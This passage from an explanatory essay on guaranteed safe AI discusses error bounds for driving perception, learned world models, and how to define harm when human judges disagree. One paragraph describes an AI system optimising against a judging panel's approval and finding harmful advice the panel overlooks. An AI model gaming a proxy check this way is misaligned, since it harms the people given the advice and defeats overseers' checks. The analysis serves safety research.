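The evidence on perception partly supports both answers. A bound wide enough to contain every possible error is easy to state but useless for control. Tight bounds exist for simple sensors in controlled settings, but those for learned camera perception on open roads are empirical. A guarantee that assumes a bound can be valid even when the actual error exceeds that bound, so monitoring the error is worthwhile, although a monitor can often check it only indirectly.

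Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defended the approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. He argued that engineers do not have to model the whole world, because they can design systems simple enough to analyse, as chip designers do with strict design rules. The warehouse with standard boards follows this strategy, but the strategy is less useful for a car that has to share streets nobody designed for it.

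*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that systems learn world models that researchers can formally analyse and whose inaccuracy they can measure. Measuring the inaccuracy would make the assumption about it more visible. But a measurement from one environment may not apply in another, so engineers would still need evidence that the model fits the environment where the system operates.

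### When nobody agrees on the true value

All these arguments assume that there is a true value to measure perception error against. For the gap vehicle, two people with tape measures will agree on the true gap to within a few millimetres, so an error of half a metre means the same thing to everyone.

Driving already includes harder cases, such as the learned models Mitra and colleagues mention that estimate a pedestrian's intent. An engineer can later check whether the pedestrian crossed, but this is only a substitute for checking intent, since someone who meant to cross may have stopped because the car did not slow down.

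"Harm" is harder still because people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate. Suppose an AI system classifies a piece of advice as harmless, and six of ten judges call it harmful. The system is wrong according to the majority, but four judges agree with it. Adding more judges would measure the disagreement more precisely but might not reveal a true value.

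An engineer can define the true value as the majority verdict of a chosen panel. Error then means disagreement with the panel, and calibration data can support a bound on how often it occurs. However, the guarantee covers agreement with the panel rather than the absence of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. A system that searches for advice the panel will approve may find advice whose harm the panel overlooks.

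The engineer could be more cautious and treat advice as harmful if any judge objects. This rule resembles a wide error bound and has a similar drawback, because a large panel may contain someone who objects to almost any medical or financial advice. The rule still fails when every judge misses the same consequence. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.
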